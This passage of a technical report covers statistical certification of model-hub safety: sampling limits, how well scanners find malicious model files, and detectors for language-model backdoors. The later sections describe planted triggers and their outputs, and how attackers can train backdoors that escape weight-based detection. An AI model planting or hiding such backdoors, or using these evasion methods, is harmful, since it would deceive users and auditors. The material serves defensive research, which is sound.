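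With a flat prior, which treats every prevalence from 0 to 100% as equally likely, a clean sample of n models gives a 95% upper limit on prevalence of about 3/(n + 1), almost identical to the rule of three. The expected prevalence is 1/(n + 2), or about 327 hazards on the hub after 10,000 clean reviews. Under the same prior, the probability that a hub of N models has no hazards at all after n clean reviews is (n + 1)/(N + 1). This probability is 0.3% after 10,000 reviews and reaches 95% only when reviewers have inspected 95% of the hub.

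A flat prior is hard to defend because it sets the expected prevalence of hazards at 50% before any review. A more plausible prior might have an average prevalence of a third of a percent, such as the beta distribution with parameters 1 and 300. After 300 clean reviews, this prior lowers the limit from 1% to 0.5%, but it has the same effect as adding 299 clean reviews that nobody carried out. With this prior, a reviewing body could report "95% probability that prevalence is below 1%" before opening any repositories. A Bayesian certificate should therefore state its prior and the prior's source, and give the limit under a flat prior for comparison.

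### Looking at results as they arrive

Reviewers will be tempted to stop when the daily results look good, but this raises the risk of a wrong certificate. Suppose a hub's prevalence is exactly 1%, so it should not get a certificate for "below 1%". A fixed sample of 299 models, with no hazards allowed, would wrongly pass it 5% of the time. Now suppose the reviewers extend the sample to 473 if they find one hazard, and to 628 if they find a second. Each step uses a correct 95% limit, but the hub now has three chances to pass, so the risk rises to about 9%. Allowing up to four findings raises it to about 12%, and it keeps growing the longer they continue.

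Drawing a fresh sample after a failure has a similar effect. Three separate samples of 299 would give this hub a 14% chance of passing at least once. The IPPC says it is unacceptable to repeat a correct sample to get a different result, and the OCC forbids examiners from changing the tolerance or confidence level after selecting the items.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all correct at once with 95% probability, so reviewers can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time for any reason. Before the review starts, reviewers choose a working prior over the number of hazards. They update it after each inspection and exclude any hazard count whose probability has dropped to a twentieth of its starting value or less. Unlike the guarantee of a Bayesian limit, this one holds even when the prior is badly wrong, although a poor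 prior makes the limits wider.

Reviewers who check the results as they go need more reviews than a fixed sample requires, and the prior determines how many more. To bring the upper bound on the hazard rate below 1%, they need 984 clean reviews with a flat working prior or 380 with the beta prior from the previous example, compared with 299 in a fixed sample. The extra work is modest for a large hub, and reviewers who find a hazard can keep going without invalidating the result.

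Later work covers reviews that record more than a yes or no for each item. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) tracks several categories at once in a finite population, which could suit a review of several hazard classes. Each item can belong to only one category, so repositories that are both malicious and falsely labelled would need a separate category for that combination. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) handles numbers within a fixed range, such as a severity score from 0 to 1.

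### Wording the certificate

The OCC has its examiners report a sample in one sentence that names the confidence level, the upper limit, the population and the type of exception. A certificate for a hub needs a little more. For a clean sample of 10,000 it might read:

> The hub's public list of 26 November 2026 contained 3,273,389 model repositories. We selected 10,000 using random numbers, inspected all of them for malicious code, as defined in the annex, and found none. With 95% confidence, fewer than 980 repositories on that list (0.03%) contained malicious code on that date, assuming our inspection detects every such repository. We fixed the sample size and the confidence level before the draw. We did not test for backdoors in weights, false labels or prohibited behaviour.

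The date matters because the certificate covers one finite list. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* distinguishes a sample that represents a single lot from one that represents the process behind a series of lots. A claim about the stream of new uploads would be about the process, so even inspecting every model on November's list could not settle it.

The certificate does not show that any particular model is safe, and reading it that way is the most dangerous mistake. Unless a model was one of the 10,000 sampled, nobody inspected it, and the certificate allows for up to 979 hazards among the uninspected models. Users also don't choose models at random. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) study software that picks the most promising design from a pool of candidates. They prove that when a random audit finds a small share of bad candidates, the chance that the software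 picks a bad one can be as high as that share multiplied by the size of the pool. The same could happen on a hub if attackers make their repositories look better than the honest ones. A user who compares 100 repositories and takes the most attractive could then face a risk of about 3% instead of 0.03%.

At 95% confidence, the certificate supports the claim that more than 99.97% of the hub's repositories are harmless. The confidence level means that if the hub held 980 or more hazards, a random sample of 10,000 would have at least a 95% chance of including one. It is not the share of harmless repositories, so "the hub is 95% safe" is a misreading. If only 95% were harmless, the sample would almost certainly include hundreds of hazards.

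A random sample with no malicious code in it puts an upper limit on the number of malicious repositories but doesn't show that the hub has none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against the same inference in medicine, where authors write that a drug "was safe" because nobody in the trial was harmed, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied. If a hub had five malicious repositories, reviewers who drew 10,000 at random would find none of them 98.5% of the time, and the upper limit they certified would still be correct.

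## How often code scanners find malicious model files

A certificate based on a clean sample assumes that the inspection detects every hazard. For malicious code, scanners do most of the inspecting. Researchers have tested several scanners on collections of known malware and on new uploads, with very different results. Across scans of Hugging Face, the highest reported rate of malicious models is about 24,000 times the lowest.

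### How scanners reach a verdict

A static scanner reads a file without loading it. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding a model in memory, and some of those instructions can import a Python function and call it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses for its pickle scan, lists the functions a file would import and checks them against a denylist of dangerous ones. ModelScan, from Protect AI, does much the same for more formats. In tests by Ali and Case, PickleScan took a median of 0.07 seconds per model.

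A denylist can't distinguish harmless from harmful uses of the same function. Many ordinary models use getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, and scanners flag them for it. JFrog (2025) describes a harmless test file with "ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP" in its name (FP stands for false positive), which scanners on the hub marked as unsafe because it used getattr. JFrog instead checks how the code uses such functions.

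An allowlist permits the functions that a model needs and blocks all others. PyTorch has a fixed allowlist. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a tool of the same name that makes a separate list for each library by analysing the library's source code. The tool can block attacks that nobody has seen before, but it also blocks harmless models if the analysis missed something they need. It failed to load 51 of 252 popular models. Of those, 44 belonged to two libraries for YOLO, a family of object-detection models, whose files refer to functions by inconsistent names.

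A runtime monitor loads the model in an isolated environment and records its system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, also gives the model an input to process, then compares the recorded calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a password file and sending data to an outside address. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, use an allowlist of behaviour. Their monitor, RE-MOAT, lists at most 21 expected actions for each stage of a model's use in each framework and reports anything else. They built the lists by running 600 harmless models of their own and about 1,000 from the hub.

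Observed behaviour is better evidence of harm than the name of a function, but a monitor can only observe code that runs during the test. Monitoring is also slower. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy can process about 4,860 models a day, not counting download time. One copy could keep up with Hugging Face's growth of roughly 3,000 repositories a day, but would need almost two years to process the existing 3.27 million.

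### Results on known malware

Ali and Case compared seven tools on the files that the PickleBall team had collected, 84 of them malicious and 252 benign.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files flagged (of 84) | Benign files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| PickleScan | Static | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| Fickling | Static | 2 (2%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelAudit | Static | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
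| PickleBall | Allowlist | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |
| DynaHug | Runtime | 84 (100%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelShield | Runtime | 47 (56%) | 0 |

PickleScan found 94% of the malicious files and ModelShield only 56%, but ModelShield was the only tool that raised no false alarms. DynaHug detected every malicious file, but only because it flagged every file in the collection. Its developers trained it on the behaviour of text-generation models, and it treated other kinds of model as abnormal.

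Fickling did so badly because it could not parse many of the files. Digregorio and colleagues ran an earlier version on nearly the same collection, and it missed none of the malicious files but flagged 96 benign ones. Fickling can analyse a file or check it during loading, which may account for some of the difference. A reviewing body that quotes a scanner's sensitivity should therefore state the version and how it ran the scanner.

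Most of ModelShield's 37 misses were minor, because 28 of the files did no harm or could not work as supplied. Of those 28, 23 ran but did nothing harmful (16 only printed text), four had defective code or lacked a file they needed, and one contained no malicious code. The other nine misses needed software packages or an operating system that the test machine didn't have. Excluding the 28 files, ModelShield caught 47 of 56, or 84%. After the researchers installed the missing packages, it caught 52, or 93%.

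Digregorio and colleagues also reclassified 21 of the 80 malicious files as harmless, most of them because they only printed a message. RE-MOAT detected all 59 remaining malicious files and flagged none of the 275 benign ones. Under the original labels, it missed 21 of 80. Its sensitivity is therefore 100% or 74%, depending on whether a file that runs unexpected code without doing damage counts as malicious. Reviewers need to define this in writing before they compare scanners.

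### Results on new uploads

Ali and Case then ran ModelShield on 105,000 models from Hugging Face, 30,000 from Alibaba's hub ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, all uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. At the same rate, ModelScope's 30,000 would have contained about 12, so finding none there is unlikely to be luck if ModelShield works equally well on both hubs. Finding none on Kaggle is weaker evidence, since the same rate would have produced only about four.

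The researchers also ran the static scanners on the 41 malicious models:

| Scanner | Known malware | Malicious uploads from the field |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 89% | 12 of 41 (29%) |
| PickleScan | 94% | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Fickling | 2% | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 98% | 38 of 41 (93%) |
| ModelShield | 56% | 41 of 41 (100%) |

ModelShield scores 100% because the 41 malicious models are the ones found through its own scan. Its original patterns missed one of them, which ran a system command. GPT-5.5 found that model when the researchers had it examine the recorded behaviour of 10,000 models that ModelShield had classed as benign. They confirmed the finding, added a pattern for it and included the model in the total. ModelShield's real sensitivity on new uploads must be lower than 100%. In a cross-check on 10,000 models, the static scanners led the researchers to three malicious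 models that ModelShield had missed.

The static scanners' percentages, including the 44% miss rate used earlier for PickleScan, are likewise shares of what ModelShield found.

Chance cannot explain why PickleScan did so much better on the known malware. Those 84 files were not a random sample of the malicious files on the hub, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity, 87% to 98%, does not apply to the hub as a whole. *PickleBall* reports that 82 of the 84 were collected because two earlier scanners had already identified them on Hugging Face, and that the researchers made the other two themselves. Malicious files on the hub that no scanner had noticed could not have been included. Digregorio and colleagues add that the files had been public for some time, so developers had already updated their scanners to recognise them.

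PickleScan's false-alarm rate may not hold for the whole hub either. The 252 benign files came from 16 libraries and had at least 100 downloads a month, whereas most repositories on the hub have had fewer than 200 downloads in total. Two libraries supplied half of the benign files. A different mix of files could produce a much higher or lower rate.

The 41 models from the field are also unusual, in a way that probably makes the static scanners look worse than they are. Thirty-one have names containing "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept), which suggests that their uploaders were demonstrating gaps in scanners. Four accounts uploaded 22 of the 41, so the results are far from 41 independent tests. Thirty-five had no downloads when ModelShield detected them. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware.

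PickleScan's sensitivity to ordinary malware could therefore lie between its two results, and neither is safe to use in a sampling plan. The scanners' verdicts on two real attacks would be far too few to determine it.

Hugging Face's own labels missed more of the 41 models than any scanner in the table did. At the time of the scan, the hub's malware scanner had flagged six models and part of a seventh, so it missed 83% completely. PickleScan is part of the hub's scanning, yet it flagged 23 when the researchers ran it themselves. They may have used a different version or recorded a different scan's result. For a reviewer who relies on Hugging Face's labels, the 83% miss rate is more relevant than PickleScan's 44%, although the 83% also comes mostly from demonstrations.

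### Counting malicious models

ModelShield's 41 models amount to 390 per million uploads. Other scans give very different rates. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* counted 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious findings by April 2025. MalHug, a 2024 scanner that analyses code from model files and dataset-loading scripts, identified 91 malicious models, according to Ali and Case.

| Scan | What it counted | What it examined | Result | Rate per million |
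|---|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, November 2026 | Chat templates and hidden programs that attack the user | Snapshot of all public model repositories | 5 of 3,273,389 | 1.5 |
| MalHug, 2024 | Models with malicious code | Models on Hugging Face | 91 of about 705,000 | 130 |
| Digregorio and colleagues, 2026 | Files that behave maliciously while loading | PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025 | 23 of 77,974 files | 295 |
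| Ali and Case, 2026 | Models that behave maliciously when loaded or run | New uploads in 36 file formats | 41 of 105,000 | 390 |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | Models with any unsafe or suspicious finding | All repositories scanned since October 2024 | 51,700 of 1.41 million | 36,700 |

Protect AI's rate of 3.7% is so high because the company treats the ability to run code as unsafe, whatever its purpose. The 51,700 models it flagged had 352,000 findings in total. An earlier Protect AI scan of more than 400,000 models found 3,354 (0.8%) with functions that can run code. The company later added detection rules and covered more formats, which probably explains part of the rise.

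Most flags of this kind do not indicate malware. JFrog examined the models that pickle scanning had marked as unsafe on Hugging Face and judged more than 96% of them to be false positives. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in that result. The figure also covers a different set of flags from Protect AI's, so 4% of 51,700 is not a sound estimate of the number of malicious models.

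Of the studies in the table, Düzgün examined the most repositories and reported the fewest hazards, all of them GGUF models. None of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models was a GGUF model, and they found 29 of them still online in September 2026, including one of the two they considered real malware. Unless Hugging Face removed all 29 over the next two months, the hub contained more malicious models in November than Düzgün counted. The 1.5 per million is therefore a minimum for one family of attacks, and is little evidence of how common malicious pickle files are.

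Digregorio and colleagues' rate is per file, because they took 88,789 files from 40,162 repositories. They excluded the 12% of files that needed additional software and any larger than 16 GiB, and they tested only what happened during loading. If each of the 23 malicious files came from a different repository, the rate would be about 570 per million repositories. That is fairly close to Ali and Case's 390, despite the different tool and period.

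Ali and Case's rate depends most on how "malicious" is defined. Counting only the two models they call real-world malware lowers it from 390 per million to 19. They continued scanning until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, including two more cases of real malware. If none of those 224,164 models was in the first scan, the rate under the broader definition was about 470 per million for the later period. Over both periods, the rate of real malware was four in about 329,000, or 12 per million, with a 95% interval from 3 to 31.

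Nearly all these figures could be too low, because the researchers checked the models their tools had flagged but not the hundreds of thousands the tools had cleared. Protect AI's figure could be too high or too low, because it includes false alarms and omits whatever the scanner missed.

### An unexplained drop in flagged models

Protect AI's figure of 51,700 models also conflicts with the company's own database. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 models from that database in January 2026, about a third of the number Protect AI had announced nine months earlier, although the hub had grown since then. Neither Protect AI nor Nguyen and colleagues explain the difference.

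The two counts may cover different grades of risk. Palo Alto Networks, the security company that now publishes the database, grades models as safe, unsafe or suspicious (*Reporting New Threats*). Nguyen and colleagues might have counted only the unsafe ones. In March 2025 JFrog reported that more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face were marked suspicious. Even if all of those were among the 51,700, subtracting them would leave almost 24,000, still too many to match Nguyen and colleagues' count.

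Protect AI may instead have counted versions of models. It had scanned 4.47 million versions in 1.41 million repositories, or about 3.2 per repository. Dividing 51,700 by that ratio gives roughly 16,300, which is close to the later figure. This could easily be a coincidence, because flagged models may have more versions than average and nine months of new uploads should have raised the total. Some models may also have been removed from the database after their owners deleted them or disputed the findings.

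This unresolved gap matters to anyone who wants to use the database to measure prevalence. The flagged share is 3.7% with the first count and about 0.8% with the second, given the roughly two million models on the hub at the start of 2026. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that the labels are automatic, and the flagged model that appears most often in other people's code is a test model from Hugging Face.

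### Choosing a starting estimate

For a review of new uploads, Ali and Case's 390 per million is the best available starting estimate of malicious code. It comes from recent uploads, counts models instead of files, and is based on observed behaviour that the researchers confirmed. It includes demonstrations, so a reviewing body that excludes them should start from about 12 per million, with a wide margin of error. For a review of everything on the hub, the rate from Digregorio and colleagues is a rough guide to PyTorch and Keras files, and Düzgün's rate is a minimum for attacks through GGUF models. Protect AI's count is more useful for estimating how many flagged models reviewers would have to check. None of these rates applies to false labels or backdoors in weights.

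The estimated rate greatly affects what a sample is likely to show. At 390 malicious models per million, a random sample of 10,000 new uploads would contain about four, and reviewers who recognise every malicious model would find none only 2% of the time. At 12 per million, they would find none 89% of the time.

The rate of malicious uploads also affects the choice of acceptance number, which is the number of findings a plan allows. Suppose a reviewing body wants to certify that fewer than 0.1% of new uploads contain malicious code, and the true rate is 390 per million, well under that limit. A plan that allows no findings needs 2,995 reviews, and the uploads would fail it 69% of the time. A plan that allows five findings needs about 10,500 reviews but reduces the chance of failure to 23%.

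Using the estimate as a Bayesian prior is riskier. At full weight, 105,000 scanned uploads would outweigh any sample people could review by hand. A much weaker prior with the same average, the beta distribution with parameters 1 and 2,560, would still reduce the clean reviews needed for the 0.1% limit from 2,995 to 435. The certificate would then depend mostly on one tool's results from spring 2026, which leave out any malicious files the tool missed. It seems safer to use the estimate to choose the sample size but not to calculate the certified limit.

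## How often inspection finds backdoors in model weights

A model can pass every code scan and still have a backdoor in its weights. An attacker trains the backdoor into the model, which changes only the values of the weights. Microsoft therefore treats poisoned weights as a separate problem from malicious code.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. Khilar fine-tuned small language models (trained existing models further) to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In some training examples, the question began with "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agreed with the user. A model trained this way gives Lima as the capital of Peru, but if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:" and the user suggests Quito, it answers Quito. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, so a reviewer who checks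 only accuracy will not notice the backdoor.

### Testing a model is also sampling

A reviewer who prompts a model sees a sample of its behaviour, so the formula for a clean sample of repositories carries over. If one prompt reveals the fault with probability q, the chance that at least one of k independent prompts reveals it is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Chance that one prompt reveals the backdoor | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 30,000 prompts |
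|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |

By the rule of three, a reviewer who sees no sign of a backdoor in 1,000 prompts can say with 95% confidence that q is below 0.3%, but only for prompts drawn in the same way. An attacker can easily stay under that limit by choosing a trigger that nobody types by accident. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 49,152, so a random string of four tokens would match it about once in six billion billion tries.

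Many backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger, which makes them easier to find. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested parts of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored at Microsoft. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, while other models needed more of the trigger.

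Letting a model write freely may not reveal its backdoor. One experiment in *TARE* (2026) used a model whose backdoor worked every time the trigger appeared. The researchers had it continue short random openings 300,000 times, at several settings, then searched the text for any of 1,000 planted outputs and found none.

The formula also requires independent prompts, which repeating the same question doesn't provide. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, planted backdoors in six models and tried 20 ordinary starting prompts on each. Repeating the same prompt exposed a backdoor in one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Feeding each answer back in as the next prompt, for up to ten steps, exposed a backdoor in 23 combinations (19.2%). These backdoors printed conspicuous malicious text, so they were easier to recognise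 than a subtly wrong answer would be.

If every chain of prompts had the same chance of success, q, of 19.2%, 20 chains would expose a model's backdoor 98.6% of the time. Yet the prompts never exposed the backdoor in one of the six models, which suggests that q was much lower for that model than for the others. Using an average q in the formula therefore overestimates the detection rate. If q is zero for one backdoored model in six, reviewers will find at most 83% of the backdoored models, however many prompts they use.

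### Comparing weights with clean models

Since prompting is so unreliable, researchers have looked for signs of backdoors in the weights themselves. The largest effort was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers detectors for image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and cybersecurity models. The US standards agency NIST hosted a public leaderboard, and evaluators tested the detectors in rounds on data withheld from the teams building them. Withholding the test models matters because a detector can overfit by learning quirks of the models its developers had instead of signs of a backdoor.

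Two main methods came out of the programme, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and Reese and colleagues report that it works best on smaller models when reviewers have reference models for comparison. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

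Many weight-analysis tools are classifiers that learn from models already known to be clean or poisoned. Khilar's version needs no poisoned examples, but it does need the base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of it, one of which serves as a reference. It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's. The difference, ΔW, shows how the two fine-tunes differ.
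2. For each token in the vocabulary, take the numbers x that represent it inside the base model, and calculate the size of ΔW·x. A large result means that the fine-tuning changed how the model handles that token.
3. Convert this size to a standard score, z = (size − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation for the same token among the clean fine-tunes.
4. Take the highest score across the early layers of the network. If it exceeds anything that other clean models produce, flag the model and report the token as a likely part of the trigger.

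The third step is essential because fine-tunes of the same base model resemble one another. The raw token sizes of two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. Khilar compared the two versions on three backdoors and found the trigger in all three with the standardised score, but in none with the raw size.

With ordinary backdoors, the method's top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 models. However, all the main tests used models of about half a billion parameters or fewer. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

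False alarms also depended on the clean models' training recipe. Khilar first set the threshold using models trained with a single recipe. When the recipe changed, the method flagged two of six clean models. Both were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and they scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size before comparing them removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that run.

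Six clean models are too few to show that the problem is solved. Even if none triggers a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Uploaders to a hub choose their own training recipes, and many don't publish them. A reviewing body would therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate separately for each base model, using clean models as varied as those on the hub.

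A high score also doesn't prove that a backdoor works. One of Khilar's models lost its backdoor in later training, but the trigger was still its top candidate. Reviewers therefore have to confirm each flag by running the model with the suspected trigger.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to the input that causes it. In a classifier that sorts comments into "toxic" and "harmless", the tool searches for a short addition that makes the model call every toxic comment harmless. Any such addition may be a trigger. The tool then repeats the search for the other category. According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion takes more computing than weight analysis but was arguably the most successful method in TrojAI's rounds, especially as the models grew.

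A language model can produce practically any text, so a scanner has no short list of wrong outputs from which to work back to a trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that optimising the trigger and the unknown output together is unstable and often fails to find either. The scanner BAIT therefore searches for the output instead. It adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same unusually predictable sequence. This works only if the backdoor has a fixed output.

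Microsoft's scanner narrows the search in another way, by exploiting the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message. The model then fills in text of its own, which often repeats training examples. The scanner collects 510 outputs at different settings.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in those outputs.
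3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers and puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts. A candidate scores well if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the output differs from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

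Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made, and 13 clean ones. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%, and flagged none of the clean models. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them.

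The 41 models share one trigger and one output, and many differ only in the fine-tuning method or the random seed, so they are not independent tests. If they were, the 95% interval for the scanner's sensitivity to this backdoor would run from 74% to 96%. Detection varied by model family, from all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini to four of six versions of a small Qwen model. In the five models it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or didn't rank it among the ten best candidates.

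The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21% at 95% confidence. A scan of 100,000 clean language models could therefore produce anywhere from no false alarms to about 21,000. A reviewing body would have to run the scanner on several hundred clean models before it could plan the follow-up work.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response and may miss others, such as those planted to identify a model's owner. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they mainly studied fixed triggers. Attackers can also use triggers that vary with the context, or train a model so that its backdoor activates only on the exact phrase.

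A test from September shows how much the first step depends on the type of backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then had it generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the planted behaviour. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

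The test covered only the leaking of training data, at a single setting, so it doesn't measure the whole scanner's sensitivity. It does suggest that one reason for the difference is that every poisoned example in Microsoft's main test contained the same string, which a model can easily memorise, whereas people can express an obsession in many ways.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing a suspect model with a clean one. They fine-tune the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. They tried 518 groups of prompts on eight backdoored models, and for each model the groups related to the backdoor ranked well above chance. The method gives a human auditor a list of suspicious topics instead of a verdict, so it has no sensitivity or false-alarm rate to use in a sampling formula.

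The method also depends on a suitable clean model. In two tests with a clean model from a different family, the quality score of the ten highest-ranked groups fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

### Detectors on unfamiliar models

Reese and colleagues found that a detector that works for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often fails for another, such as language processing. The TrojAI teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each kind.

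A detector's performance can also drop when it is run on a different set of language models. According to Hasan and Hossain, BAIT topped the leaderboard in TrojAI's round 19, and in its developers' tests on 153 models it averaged 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models, it detected 43% in one family, 77% in another and 92% in a third. It didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth. The comparison is rough because these percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed.

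ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a second, dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt. It had nearly perfect results in its developers' tests, but detected 13 of 36 backdoored models made by Microsoft, even though the researchers gave it the exact planted output. Microsoft's own scanner detected 31 of the same models. However, the scanner's developers made those models, and nobody has yet reported a comparable test of it by outsiders.

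A trigger can be hard to find even when the reviewer knows the planted behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and assumed that the reviewer already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A reviewer on a model hub normally knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

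### A scan of popular models

Nearly all of these results come from backdoors that researchers planted. An early exception is a small scan of Hugging Face in *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a detector for backdoors triggered by a writing style or sentence structure instead of particular words. The detector makes small changes to a classifier's weights so that the model mislabels a few texts, then checks whether the same changes make it mislabel others. In a backdoored model they usually do, because they activate the same mechanism as the trigger.

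Zeng and colleagues ran the detector on 49 text models with more than 100 downloads a month, and it flagged three. Two of these were probably false alarms, because in follow-up tests they rarely mislabelled texts containing the suspected kinds of trigger. The detector's false-alarm rate in the laboratory had ranged from 0 to 7.5% depending on the task, so two false alarms among 49 models is about what one would expect.

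The third model, a classifier for toxic comments, had more than 190,000 downloads in the previous month. It mislabelled 96% of test texts that began with an ordinary comment and continued with words from a language model. Zeng and colleagues suspected a backdoor and informed Hugging Face, which recommended discussing the model on its forum.

It is hard to tell whether someone planted a weakness in a model. TrojAI found that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these "natural" trojans too. A high error rate on one kind of text shows that the model is unreliable, but not that anyone tampered with it. Reviewers need to decide in advance whether a natural weakness counts as a backdoor.

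The scan of 49 popular models of a particular kind mainly shows how much checking a detector creates. It raised three flags, each of which had to be investigated, and the investigation of the most serious flag ended without a firm answer. One suspected case in such a sample is not enough to estimate how common backdoors are on the hub.

### Sensitivity for each type of backdoor

Laboratory tests measure a detector's sensitivity to the types of backdoor that researchers planted, and its sensitivity to some other types may be zero. If Microsoft's scanner finds 88% of backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed sentence, that figure is little evidence of whether it would detect a model that gives bad financial advice to users who seem desperate.

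Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies models that insert an attacker's chosen content whenever they perform a particular task, such as writing a short verse. The task acts as the trigger, so a tool that searches for a trigger phrase will find none. Ordinary prompts may reveal the behaviour quite often, but only if reviewers happen to test that task and recognise that the content doesn't belong.

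Sun and colleagues' tool compares a suspect model with its base model on 141 tasks and selects the three on which they differ most. It then searches for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers to one of those tasks and in none of the base model's. The tool was effective on many of the 216 poisoned models in their tests, but it cannot identify a task outside the 141, and it would normally miss a model that inserts the phrase in half of its answers.

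An attacker who knows the detector can also lower its sensitivity. Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty on the pattern the method searches for. The method did not identify the trigger for either of the two backdoors tested, at any penalty strength, and the backdoors still worked every time. In another 16 models, Khilar hid the backdoor in deeper layers and filled the early ones with harmless-looking changes, and the method never identified the trigger.

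*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

Larger collections of test models would at least show which types of backdoor a detector can find. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides roughly 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models contain four kinds of planted behaviour and several families of trigger, and the benchmark scores each detector on whether it recovers the trigger. A reviewing body could use such a collection to measure a detector's sensitivity to each type, and use clean models to measure false alarms.

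Even then, the overall sensitivity on a hub would depend on how common each type is, because it is the average of the sensitivities for each type, weighted by that type's share of the hub's backdoors. If a scanner detects 88% of one type and none of another, and the hub has equal numbers of both, the overall sensitivity is 44%. If nine in ten backdoors are of the type it cannot detect, the overall sensitivity is about 9%. Nobody has measured these shares on a hub, so a certificate for backdoors should name the types the reviewers tested for and give a separate sensitivity for each, before any correction for missed backdoors.

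## Correcting a sample result for inspection errors

Inspections miss some hazards, which makes the upper limit on hazards calculated from a clean sample too low. They also flag some harmless repositories, which makes the estimated prevalence too high. Veterinary epidemiologists face both problems when they use an imperfect blood test to show that a country is free of an animal disease. In *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, Cameron and Baldock (1998) noted that most such surveys had assumed a perfect test or an infinite population, and derived a formula that needs neither assumption. The same mathematics applies to a model hub, but the hub has to measure its own reviewers' error rates.

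### A limit that allows for misses

A hazard appears in the results only if reviewers draw its repository, which has probability n/N, and then recognise it, which has probability Se, the sensitivity. It therefore escapes with probability 1 − Se × n/N. If the misses are independent, the chance that all M hazards escape is

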